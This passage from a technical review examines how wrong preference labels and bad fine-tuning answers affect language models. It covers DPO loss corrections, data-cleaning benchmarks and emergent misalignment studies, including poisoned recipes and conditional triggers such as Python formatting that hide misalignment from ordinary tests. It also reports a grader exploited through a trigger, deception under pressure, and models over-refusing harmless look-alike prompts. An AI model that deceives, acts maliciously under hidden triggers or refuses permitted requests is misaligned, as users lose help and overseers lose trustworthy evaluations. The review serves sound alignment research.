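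### Whether reinforcement learning passes the errors on

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does. In PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the labels reach the language model only through the reward model.

Their theoretical argument compares upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best achievable reward. DPO has the lower limit on the training data and the higher one on new data. But a higher limit doesn't mean the actual shortfall is larger, and the derivation leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their experiments are better evidence. On two real datasets, attackers could more easily work out which preference data a model was trained on if it was trained with DPO.

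Tan and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. On three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94% to 96% accuracy, but SFT stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. It also stored most of the planted numbers, while GRPO stored none. Even when a two-digit number appeared 64 times in the data, the model produced it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, so GRPO had few chances to reward it.

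GRPO's reward came from an exact check of the answer, not from a reward model with errors of its own. Still, the result suggests when a memorised preference error will matter in RLHF. If a reward model has memorised a high score for one harmful reply, the error can affect the language model only if that model produces something similar during training, which may never happen. If the reward model gives high scores to a whole class of harmful replies, the language model needs to produce only a few of them for reinforcement learning to make the rest more likely.

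## Experiments that flip or clean preference labels

If overfitting were fully benign, a language model trained on enough noisy preference labels would do almost as well as one trained on clean labels, and cleaning the data would help little. Researchers have tested this by flipping labels on purpose and by removing or discounting labels that look wrong. They usually find that noise makes models worse. But noise can do this even if a model never fits the wrong labels, so readers need to know how long each training run lasted and how the researchers chose the final checkpoint to judge whether overfitting caused the harm.

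### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how a model's performance falls as the noise rate rises. They used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and write helpful replies to prompts from Anthropic's dataset. They generated eight responses to each prompt, grouped them into four pairs, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label the better response in each pair. They then introduced errors into these labels at rates from 5% to 50% and trained T5-Large on the result with DPO. They measured performance by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

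Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models still beat the starting model at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

A model could produce the same curve without memorising any wrong labels. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule from Im and Li's analysis, learning a preference takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise as with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. A dataset of fixed size can fairly easily meet the first increases, but it quickly becomes too small as noise rises further.

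Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error. The first flipped labels at random, the second made errors more likely on pairs of closely matched responses, and the third added random error to each response's reward before comparing the two. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters more than the type. However, in all three, the correct label remained more likely than the wrong one for any given pair. The researchers did not test systematic errors, such as a misread rule that makes labellers wrong about a whole topic.

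Increasing β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not limit the damage, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse. If memorised errors had caused most of the harm, restricting the model's fit might have helped, so these results are evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak because a larger β does not stop DPO from fitting its labels if training continues.

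Keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even when the threshold removed over half the data. It did not help against random flips, which are equally common among close and clear-cut pairs. The filter used the same large reward model that defined the correct answers, an advantage no developer has in practice.

Gao and colleagues do not report how many passes they made over the data or how they chose the final checkpoint. Their experiment compares noisy labels with clean ones, but it cannot show whether the models had fitted the flipped labels.

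### Randomising graded labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used HelpSteer2, a training set of 8,677 pairs of responses that people graded on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The reward model learns thresholds that divide the difference between two responses' scores into these seven levels. They replaced some of the grades with random ones, trained the model for five passes through the data, and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model prefers the better response.

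A random grade often still favours the correct response. If the original grade favoured one response, three of the seven possible replacements favour the same response, three favour the other and one is a tie. Randomising half the grades therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Counting each tie as half an error gives a noise rate of 25%, the same as replacing half of a set of two-way labels with coin tosses.

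| Grades randomised | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 65.4% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.2% | 39.8% |

Accuracy on safety pairs held up well until more than half the grades were random. It fell below 50% when every grade was random, so the starting model's existing abilities can't fully explain the result. More likely, the model already represented the difference between safe and unsafe responses, and a modest surplus of correct labels was enough to train it to reward the safe ones. Im and Li's tests on Llama support this explanation, since the behaviour that the model's embeddings separated well withstood more label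 flips.

Small differences in the table may be chance, because all the runs used the same random seed. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was higher with all the grades randomised (66.8%) than with half of them randomised (61.9%), which cannot be a real benefit of noise. The paper also lists two RM-Bench safety scores for the method with clean labels, 90.7% and 87.3%, a gap as large as the apparent drop from randomising a quarter of the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance with a quarter of the grades randomised as matching the clean baseline. This is true of the RM-Bench average, but the RewardBench score fell by 4 points.

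They found almost no loss from a second type of noise, which they call systematic, even when it affected every training example. This noise moves each grade up or down one step at random. A grade of +1 can become 0 or +2 but never −1, so the noise never reverses a preference. Because the direction is random, it doesn't resemble the errors of a labeller who consistently misapplies a rule.

The reward models did not fit all of their noisy labels. Their accuracy on the training data fell as the noise increased, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that the models resisted memorising the errors. The training procedure may explain much of this. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and the validation set in the noise experiments had no added errors. If they applied the same rule in those experiments, they were stopping early based on cleaner labels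 than most developers have, and the results provide little evidence about what would have happened if the models had gone on to fit every label.

Their comparison with an ordinary reward model shows why the size of errors should be measured as well as accuracy. After training on the original grades, the ordinary model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.8 reward points and as much as 20. The graded model misranked 282, by an average of 0.5 and never more than about 2.5. In RLHF with β = 0.1, a mistaken gap of 20 would shift the relative log-probability of two responses by 200 nats. Some of the difference in error size is due to scale, because a penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the graded model's rewards small, including those for pairs it ranks correctly.

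### Label smoothing and its mirror image

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can change the loss instead of the data. Let z be the reward margin in favour of the response that the label marks as better, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the usual DPO loss. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z)

Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, this simplifies to

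ℓ(z) + εz

Label smoothing is ordinary DPO plus a penalty proportional to the margin z. The smoothed loss is lowest when σ(z) = 1 − ε, which means z = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2.

The best margin is now finite, but it is still positive for every label, including the wrong ones. A large enough model will therefore rank every pair as labelled, only with less confidence. That confidence can still be high. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion.

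Ray Chowdhury and colleagues refer to this method as conservative DPO, or cDPO, and propose an alternative called robust DPO, or rDPO. They look for a loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. The solution is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

which simplifies to

ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

To check this, let z be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. The first part averages to (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), which equals ℓ(z) + εz. The second part averages to −εz, because the factor 1 − 2ε cancels. The sum is ℓ(z), the clean loss.

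Smoothing penalises large margins, but the rDPO loss keeps falling without limit as the margin z grows. With ε = 0.1, that loss is ℓ(z) − 0.125z. If the model can memorise a pair separately, rDPO therefore pushes it harder towards the recorded label than ordinary DPO does, even when that label is wrong. The correction works only when many pairs share a pattern, so that the extra pushes from wrong labels are offset by those from correct ones.

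rDPO's advantage is that it gives wrong labels less relative weight than DPO does. In the earlier example, with margins of 2 on correctly labelled pairs and −2 on flipped ones, each flipped pair gets about 7 times the gradient weight of a correct pair under DPO. Under rDPO, the ratio is about 4 with ε = 0.1 and 1.4 with ε = 0.4. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, it is about 41, because the correct pairs have almost reached their target margin and get very little weight.

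Smoothing also counts the noise twice. If 10% of labels are flipped and the model learns only the shared pattern, the flips alone limit the optimal DPO margin to 2.2. Adding smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it to about 1.5.

### Checkpoints from one noisy run

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 training pairs, then trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes over the data. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the original labels and the final scores. The researchers report scores at five points in training, so readers can compare earlier and later checkpoints.

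| Steps | Passes over the data | DPO, clean labels | DPO, noisy labels | cDPO, noisy labels | rDPO, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Ordinary DPO on noisy labels did best at the first checkpoint, while on clean labels it stayed at 0.99 throughout. This design is the most informative in this section because it separates the effect of worse labels from the effect of training on them for longer. In this run, longer training on the flipped labels appears to have done some harm.

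The harm can't have come from complete interpolation, though, because the score dropped during the first pass, before the model had trained on any pair twice. The same review could still appear in up to three pairs. The researchers don't report what share of the flipped labels the model had fitted at each checkpoint. The score dipped sharply at 400 steps and then recovered, which suggests that the scores are unstable.

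To isolate the effect of interpolation, an experiment would have to continue both the clean and noisy runs for many more passes and track how many flipped labels the model reproduces. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for longer, but on naturally noisy labels and without a clean run for comparison.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got a different ranking of the methods on the same film-review data when they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning. The final score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model but hurt DPO at the same noise rate.

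They also tried rDPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data without flipping any labels. Of the four values of ε they tried, 0.1 gave the highest accuracy on test labels. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. Published estimates of the dataset's noise rate start at about 25%, so if those estimates were right and the errors were random, ε should have been at least 0.25. The best value may instead reflect how strongly the loss should widen the margin. That would fit Yang and colleagues' safety tests, where rDPO also did better than DPO and cDPO did worse.

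### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods look for wrong labels by asking GPT-4o or a set of reward models which response is better. Others ignore the labels and select examples by prompt complexity or by how predictable the responses are. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses for one pass, then trained it with DPO for another, and measured the average score a separate reward model gave its answers.

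Training on cleaned data produced a lower average score than training on the original data in 30 of the 52 combinations of cleaning method and dataset. Only one method improved the score on all four datasets. It uses six public reward models to rank the two responses in each pair and removes the pair if most of the rankings contradict the label.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove pairs the majority disputes | Flip their labels instead |
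|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping the disputed labels halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. If most of those labels were wrong, flipping them should also have helped, because it would have corrected more errors than it introduced. Removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons across the five methods that come in both versions. Yeh and Li examined 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label doesn't fix the problem. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses can be harmful.

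Cleaning can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to label errors. Two of the methods keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety, without checking any labels. On HH-RLHF, they discard over 95% of the 160,800 training pairs, yet the scores rose to 6.72 and 6.77, compared with 6.11 after removing the pairs that GPT-4o judged to be mislabelled.

One possible reason is that a smaller dataset means less training. With 64 pairs per step, one pass over HH-RLHF takes about 2,500 DPO steps, while one pass over 6,000 pairs takes about 94. Every dataset gets one pass in the benchmark, so heavy filtering also acts as early stopping. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from shorter training alone.

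The successful voting method also relies on outside information, because its six reward models were trained on other preference data. Another reward model scores the results and may share the six models' biases, although two further reward models also mostly ranked this method best. GPT-4o also compared answers from the models trained on cleaned and original data, but this measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would each score 65% if 30% of comparisons were ties.

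PrefCleanBench reports much less favourable results for rDPO than rDPO's inventors did. Without cleaning, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets, and its score of 4.24 on HH-RLHF was the lowest of the eight training algorithms tested. Removing the disputed pairs raised that score by 1.15, almost as much as the 1.29 gained by DPO. Cleaning should have helped rDPO less if it had already corrected for most of the harmful noise. The pairs that the vote removes from HH-RLHF probably differ from the random flips that rDPO assumes.

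All of these experiments compare original data with cleaned data after a single pass. They measure the value of a cleaning method, but they cannot show whether fitting the removed labels would have harmed generalization.

### Finding bad labels during training

Some newer methods decide which labels to trust while the reward model is learning. Pan and colleagues, whose audit of HH-RLHF appeared earlier, proposed SelectiveRM in May 2026. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of points with another. Here, one collection consists of responses with their recorded labels, and the other consists of responses with the model's current predictions. The cost of a match is

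squared distance between the two responses' embeddings + disagreement between the label and the prediction

A label is therefore easy to match if it agrees with what the model predicts for similar responses. At each training step, SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data and ignores the rest. The best share was close to one minus the noise rate, so a developer would need at least a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong.

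The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and trained a small network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.089 to 0.057. Most of the improvement came from leaving some labels unmatched; a version that did this without comparing embeddings reached 0.062.

The 36% reduction in the reward model's error improved the safety of language models trained on its rewards by less than 2 percentage points. On HarmBench, the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.727 with the ordinary reward model to 0.745 with SelectiveRM, and that of LLaMA2-7B rose from 0.953 to 0.965. The improvement may have been small because many of the corrected rewards did not change which responses the language models learned to prefer.

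Every method in this comparison, including the ordinary one, used early stopping. Training could last up to 600 passes but ended after 30 passes without improvement. Selecting labels can therefore improve on early stopping alone, at least with this small network, but the results do not show how either approach compares with a network that has fitted every flipped label.

SelectiveRM also depends on wrong labels differing from the labels on similar requests. If labellers marked every question about ibuprofen as dangerous, those labels would be consistent and the method would keep them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors imitate a consistent pattern. It could also discard a correct label marking a request about a fake pacemaker recall as dangerous, because similar-looking requests are harmless.

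Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, published in October, address this problem by adding a small set of clean labels. For each example x, their method estimates two error rates: μ(x), the chance that a true 1 appears in the data as 0, and ν(x), the chance that a true 0 appears as 1. It then replaces a recorded label r with

(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

In the earlier example, labellers mark 30% of harmless prompts for refusal and never make the opposite mistake. If 1 means "refuse", ν is 0.3 and μ is 0. A recorded refusal stays at 1, while a recorded compliance becomes −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. The corrected labels for harmless prompts average 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × (0.3/0.7) = 0, which is their true label.

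The error rates can't be determined from noisy labels alone, so CleanRM estimates them by using optimal transport to align the corrected labels with clean labels on similar examples. It then trains the reward model with a loss that, on average, equals the loss on clean labels if the estimates are right. If both error rates equal ε for every example, this loss has the same form as rDPO's.

Pan, Yang and colleagues report that their method produces more accurate reward models and better results after RLHF than competing methods do. But it depends on its clean examples. If they include no medication questions, the estimator has no direct data on how often labellers get those wrong. Like rDPO's, the correction also works only on average, so a model with enough capacity and training time could still memorise individual errors.

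### Noisy rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can also use rewards from an automatic check, such as whether a model's solution to a maths problem matches an answer key. In 2026, one study of this kind of training found no safe level of noise in the rewards, while another found that models tolerated noise rates up to about 30%.

Different kinds of error could produce such a conflict. If a checker reverses its verdict at random 30% of the time, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The model tries each problem many times, so the errors tend to average out and correct answers still get more reward. But if the answer key is wrong for 30% of the problems, correct answers to those problems never get any reward, while answers that match the faulty key always get the full reward. More attempts don't correct this kind of error.

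A faulty answer key does less damage if the model never produces the wrong answer it lists. Every attempt then earns zero, so a method such as GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, gets no training signal. Errors that match the model's common mistakes are more dangerous because the model will often produce those answers and be rewarded for them. A wrong preference label is like a faulty answer key in that it stays the same however many times the model trains on it.

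## Experiments that mix wrong answers into instruction data

Overfitting can be benign only if fitting a wrong label has little effect beyond that example. Du and colleagues' arithmetic networks met this condition, because they memorised about 2,000 wrong sums and still got nearly every new sum right. Large pretrained models don't always meet it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

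That dataset contained only bad answers, unlike a noisy dataset, where most are good. Several teams have since mixed good and bad answers to find out how many bad ones can be included before the model gets worse.

### How many bad answers a model tolerates

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers three times, then tested it on 44 prompts such as "hey I feel bored". A response counted as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not.

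The team then kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, misalignment appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and it was still mild.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with five different shares of wrong answers, from 10% to 90%. Three experts sorted answers about code, finance, health and law into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Each model trained for one pass on 6,000 examples from one subject, then answered about 100 new questions on that subject. Training on each mixture was repeated three times. The table shows how many of the fine-tuned model's answers were graded poor or dangerous by a language model when the training data included obviously wrong answers.

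| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave four such answers on code and none on the other subjects.

Ouyang and colleagues warn of a dramatic decline when only 10% of the data is wrong, though they also call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant. The decline is in the number of answers graded excellent, which fell from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. Raising the share of wrong answers to 50% changed these numbers much less, to 17, 32 and 6. Most of the decline therefore probably came from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. The researchers could have tested this by fine-tuning a model only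 on correct answers, but they compared their models with the original GPT-4o instead.

They also asked moral questions unrelated to the training subject. No model gave answers graded as evil when half or less of its data was wrong. At 90% wrong, the rate was between 22% and 47% for the finance and law models, while the code models never gave such answers. (The published figures for health repeat those for finance, so they add no evidence.)

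A model that copied the nearest training answer would have given about 50 bad answers per 100 when half its data was wrong, rather than the 8 to 10 observed. However, the researchers tested at a temperature of zero, where the model always writes its most likely next token. So a model that had learned to give bad advice a quarter of the time might score perfectly, then give bad advice to many real users.

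Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, report a much lower threshold. They mixed wrong medical answers into a general instruction dataset, then tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they had said when asked plainly. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell 25% from its original level, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell 8%. On a second test, Llama's deception rate varied erratically, from 25.7% with no bad data to 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, so small differences on this test mean little.

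These thresholds differ partly because the teams counted different failures. A model can slightly distort the truth under pressure long before it recommends a crime. Judges also usually rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate depends on where researchers set both cut-offs. The good answers in the rest of the dataset may affect the thresholds even more.

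### Harm that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat replies and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result for one pass. They trained at least three models per mixture and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, no more than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

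The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code also gave some misaligned answers to these prompts.

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% added less than 3 percentage points for GPT-4o, probably because all the coding answers were insecure in both mixtures. The chat replies taught the model to behave well in chat, but nothing in the data taught it to do so when a prompt looked like code.

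A second experiment used 6,000 recipes. The fish recipes contained poison and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't about recipes, but only if they were about fish or the sea.

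More bad data did not always make the answers worse. In the insecure-code experiment, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares of bad data: 20%, 50% and 90%. When they offered the models a single wish, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. A developer who relied on that question alone could wrongly conclude that adding bad data had made the model safer.

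*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) offers the best evidence that correct answers to similar questions matter more than the overall share of bad answers. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat replies. Some versions of the dataset left out part of the bad advice, and others replaced part of it with correct answers to the same questions. Each version had three training runs of equal length. The shares in the table were calculated from the published counts.

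| Change to the bad advice | Bad share of all data | Bad share of medical advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 43% | 100% | 26.8% |
| Delete half | 33% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Correct a quarter | 37.5% | 75% | 19.5% |
| Correct half | 25% | 50% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad advice left more bad answers in the data than deleting half of it, yet the model was clearly less misaligned. After deletion, every remaining medical answer was still bad, so the pattern was as consistent as before. Adding correct answers to new medical questions also helped, but less than correcting the original answers. (Flipping disputed preference labels usually worked less well than removing them, but a flipped label doesn't supply a correct answer.)

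Ordinary chat replies made up half of Epifano's original dataset but did not hide the misalignment, although they did hide it in models trained on insecure code. Medical advice looks much more like chat than code does, which may have made the two harder for the model to separate. Similarity to the training data still matters to some extent. After training on wrong career advice, a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gave misaligned answers most often on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training data, and less often on questions about its own worldview.

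Much of this damage appeared after one pass over the data, when the models had probably not fitted every wrong answer. Early stopping may therefore do little to prevent the damage.

### Why shared errors spread and random ones cancel

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match a recognisable concept. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened a feature that normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. They named this feature the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

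They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. If a thousand training examples give harmful advice, the model can fit them by learning a thousand separate exceptions or by acting more like a character who gives harmful advice. This one change of character makes all thousand answers more likely, but it also affects how the model answers everything else.

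Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad answers only in the training subject, but that the general solution, giving bad answers across subjects, is more stable and efficient. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), shifting a model's internal activity in the shared persona direction made 45% of its answers misaligned, while an equal shift in a random direction had no effect.

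Errors with nothing in common can't add up in this way. Suppose 600 of 6,000 training answers are wrong, and each one moves the model's weights by one unit. The total movement is 600 units if they all move the weights in the same direction, but only about √600, or 24 units, if the directions are random, because most of the movement cancels. GPT-4o already gives good advice, so the correct answers would at first produce only small updates and do little to counter errors that move the weights in the same direction.

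*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares the effects of random errors and a model's own errors on small transformers learning addition. The models still performed well when random answers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers in their 19-digit training sums. They did worse after training on answers they had generated themselves, even when those answers were about as accurate. A model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern, which further training reinforces.

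A model can't learn when to refuse from labels with close to 80% noise. Random wrong answers to a long sum are nearly all different, so the correct answer is still the most common even if it appears only 20% of the time. A refusal label has only one wrong value, so the wrong decision becomes more common than the right one once more than half the labels on similar prompts are wrong.

A pattern may also have to be fairly reliable before a model learns it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a grader that wrongly accepts answers containing a certain trigger. When the grader made this mistake every time, training collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower, and at 50% the model did not exploit the mistake.

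### Harmless answers that the model disbelieves

The bad advice in most of these experiments could hurt someone, so a model might associate it with malice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that harmless false answers can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest maths mistakes, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

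The more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers in free-form writing but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that saying things it represents as false pushes the model towards general dishonesty.

A second experiment helps to separate the effect of the model disbelieving an answer from the effect of the answer being wrong. For each of 12 facts, one dataset contained instructions to assert a false version, and another described a world in which that version was true. Training on the descriptions made the model believe the false version more deeply, and it produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two datasets also differed in wording, so belief may not explain the whole difference in misalignment.

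This is mildly reassuring about human labels, since honest mistakes are usually believable. But it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The conflict could be partly because their grader excluded satirical and absurd answers, which were more common after training on obviously wrong advice. Both comparisons trained only on wrong answers, so neither shows whether a small share of believable mistakes generalizes.

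Deliberately misleading answers also imply a different character than honest mistakes do. Betley and colleagues made a version of the insecure-code dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The answers were the same, but models trained on this version seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned preparing class materials. The innocent explanation for the bad answers had reduced the spread of misalignment but not eliminated it.

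### How quickly good examples repair the damage

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on good answers. Misalignment had almost disappeared after 35 steps of four examples each, and they describe it as fully suppressed after 200 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

A few hundred examples are unlikely to overwrite thousands of separately memorised mistakes, so the quick recovery fits the idea that one shared trait caused the broad effect. The narrow effect lasted longer. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some of its other misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

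Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether recovery is this quick. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. The model may have learned to give longer answers before it learned to give safer ones. They used a different model and subject, so their result doesn't show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery.

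Epifano found that a short round of repair training on correct medical advice reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than training on the same amount of general chat.

A good score on ordinary tests also doesn't prove that the repair is complete. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful replies, which brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero. With the Python formatting instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without it. That is still very low, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

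### Refusals that spread without a wrong label

Refusals also share a pattern that a model can learn as one trait, and they can spread to harmless prompts even when every label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports an experiment with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After four passes through this data, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But they also refused many harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process. On XSTest, a hand-written set of such prompts, Qwen refused 34% and Llama 21%. On OR-Bench, a larger, automatically generated set, Qwen refused 66% and Llama 41%.

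In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, even for a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), by contrast, models rarely over-refused at first but did so more as training went on, although their data contained no refusals. These findings are compatible because a model can become more likely to refuse long before refusal is its most likely response.

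The explanation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the same kernel as the linear theory of fine-tuning. Training on a refusal of prompt x changes the probability of refusing another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x)

which measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's weights. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, K was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and it hardly changed during training. The model therefore could not learn to refuse one kind without becoming more likely to refuse the other.

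The researchers reduced this similarity by training the model's middle layers to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, then training it on the same refusal data as before. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 29% of OR-Bench prompts instead of 66%, while its safety score fell by only one percentage point. The labels were the same in both cases, so how far refusal spreads to other prompts depends heavily on the model's internal features.

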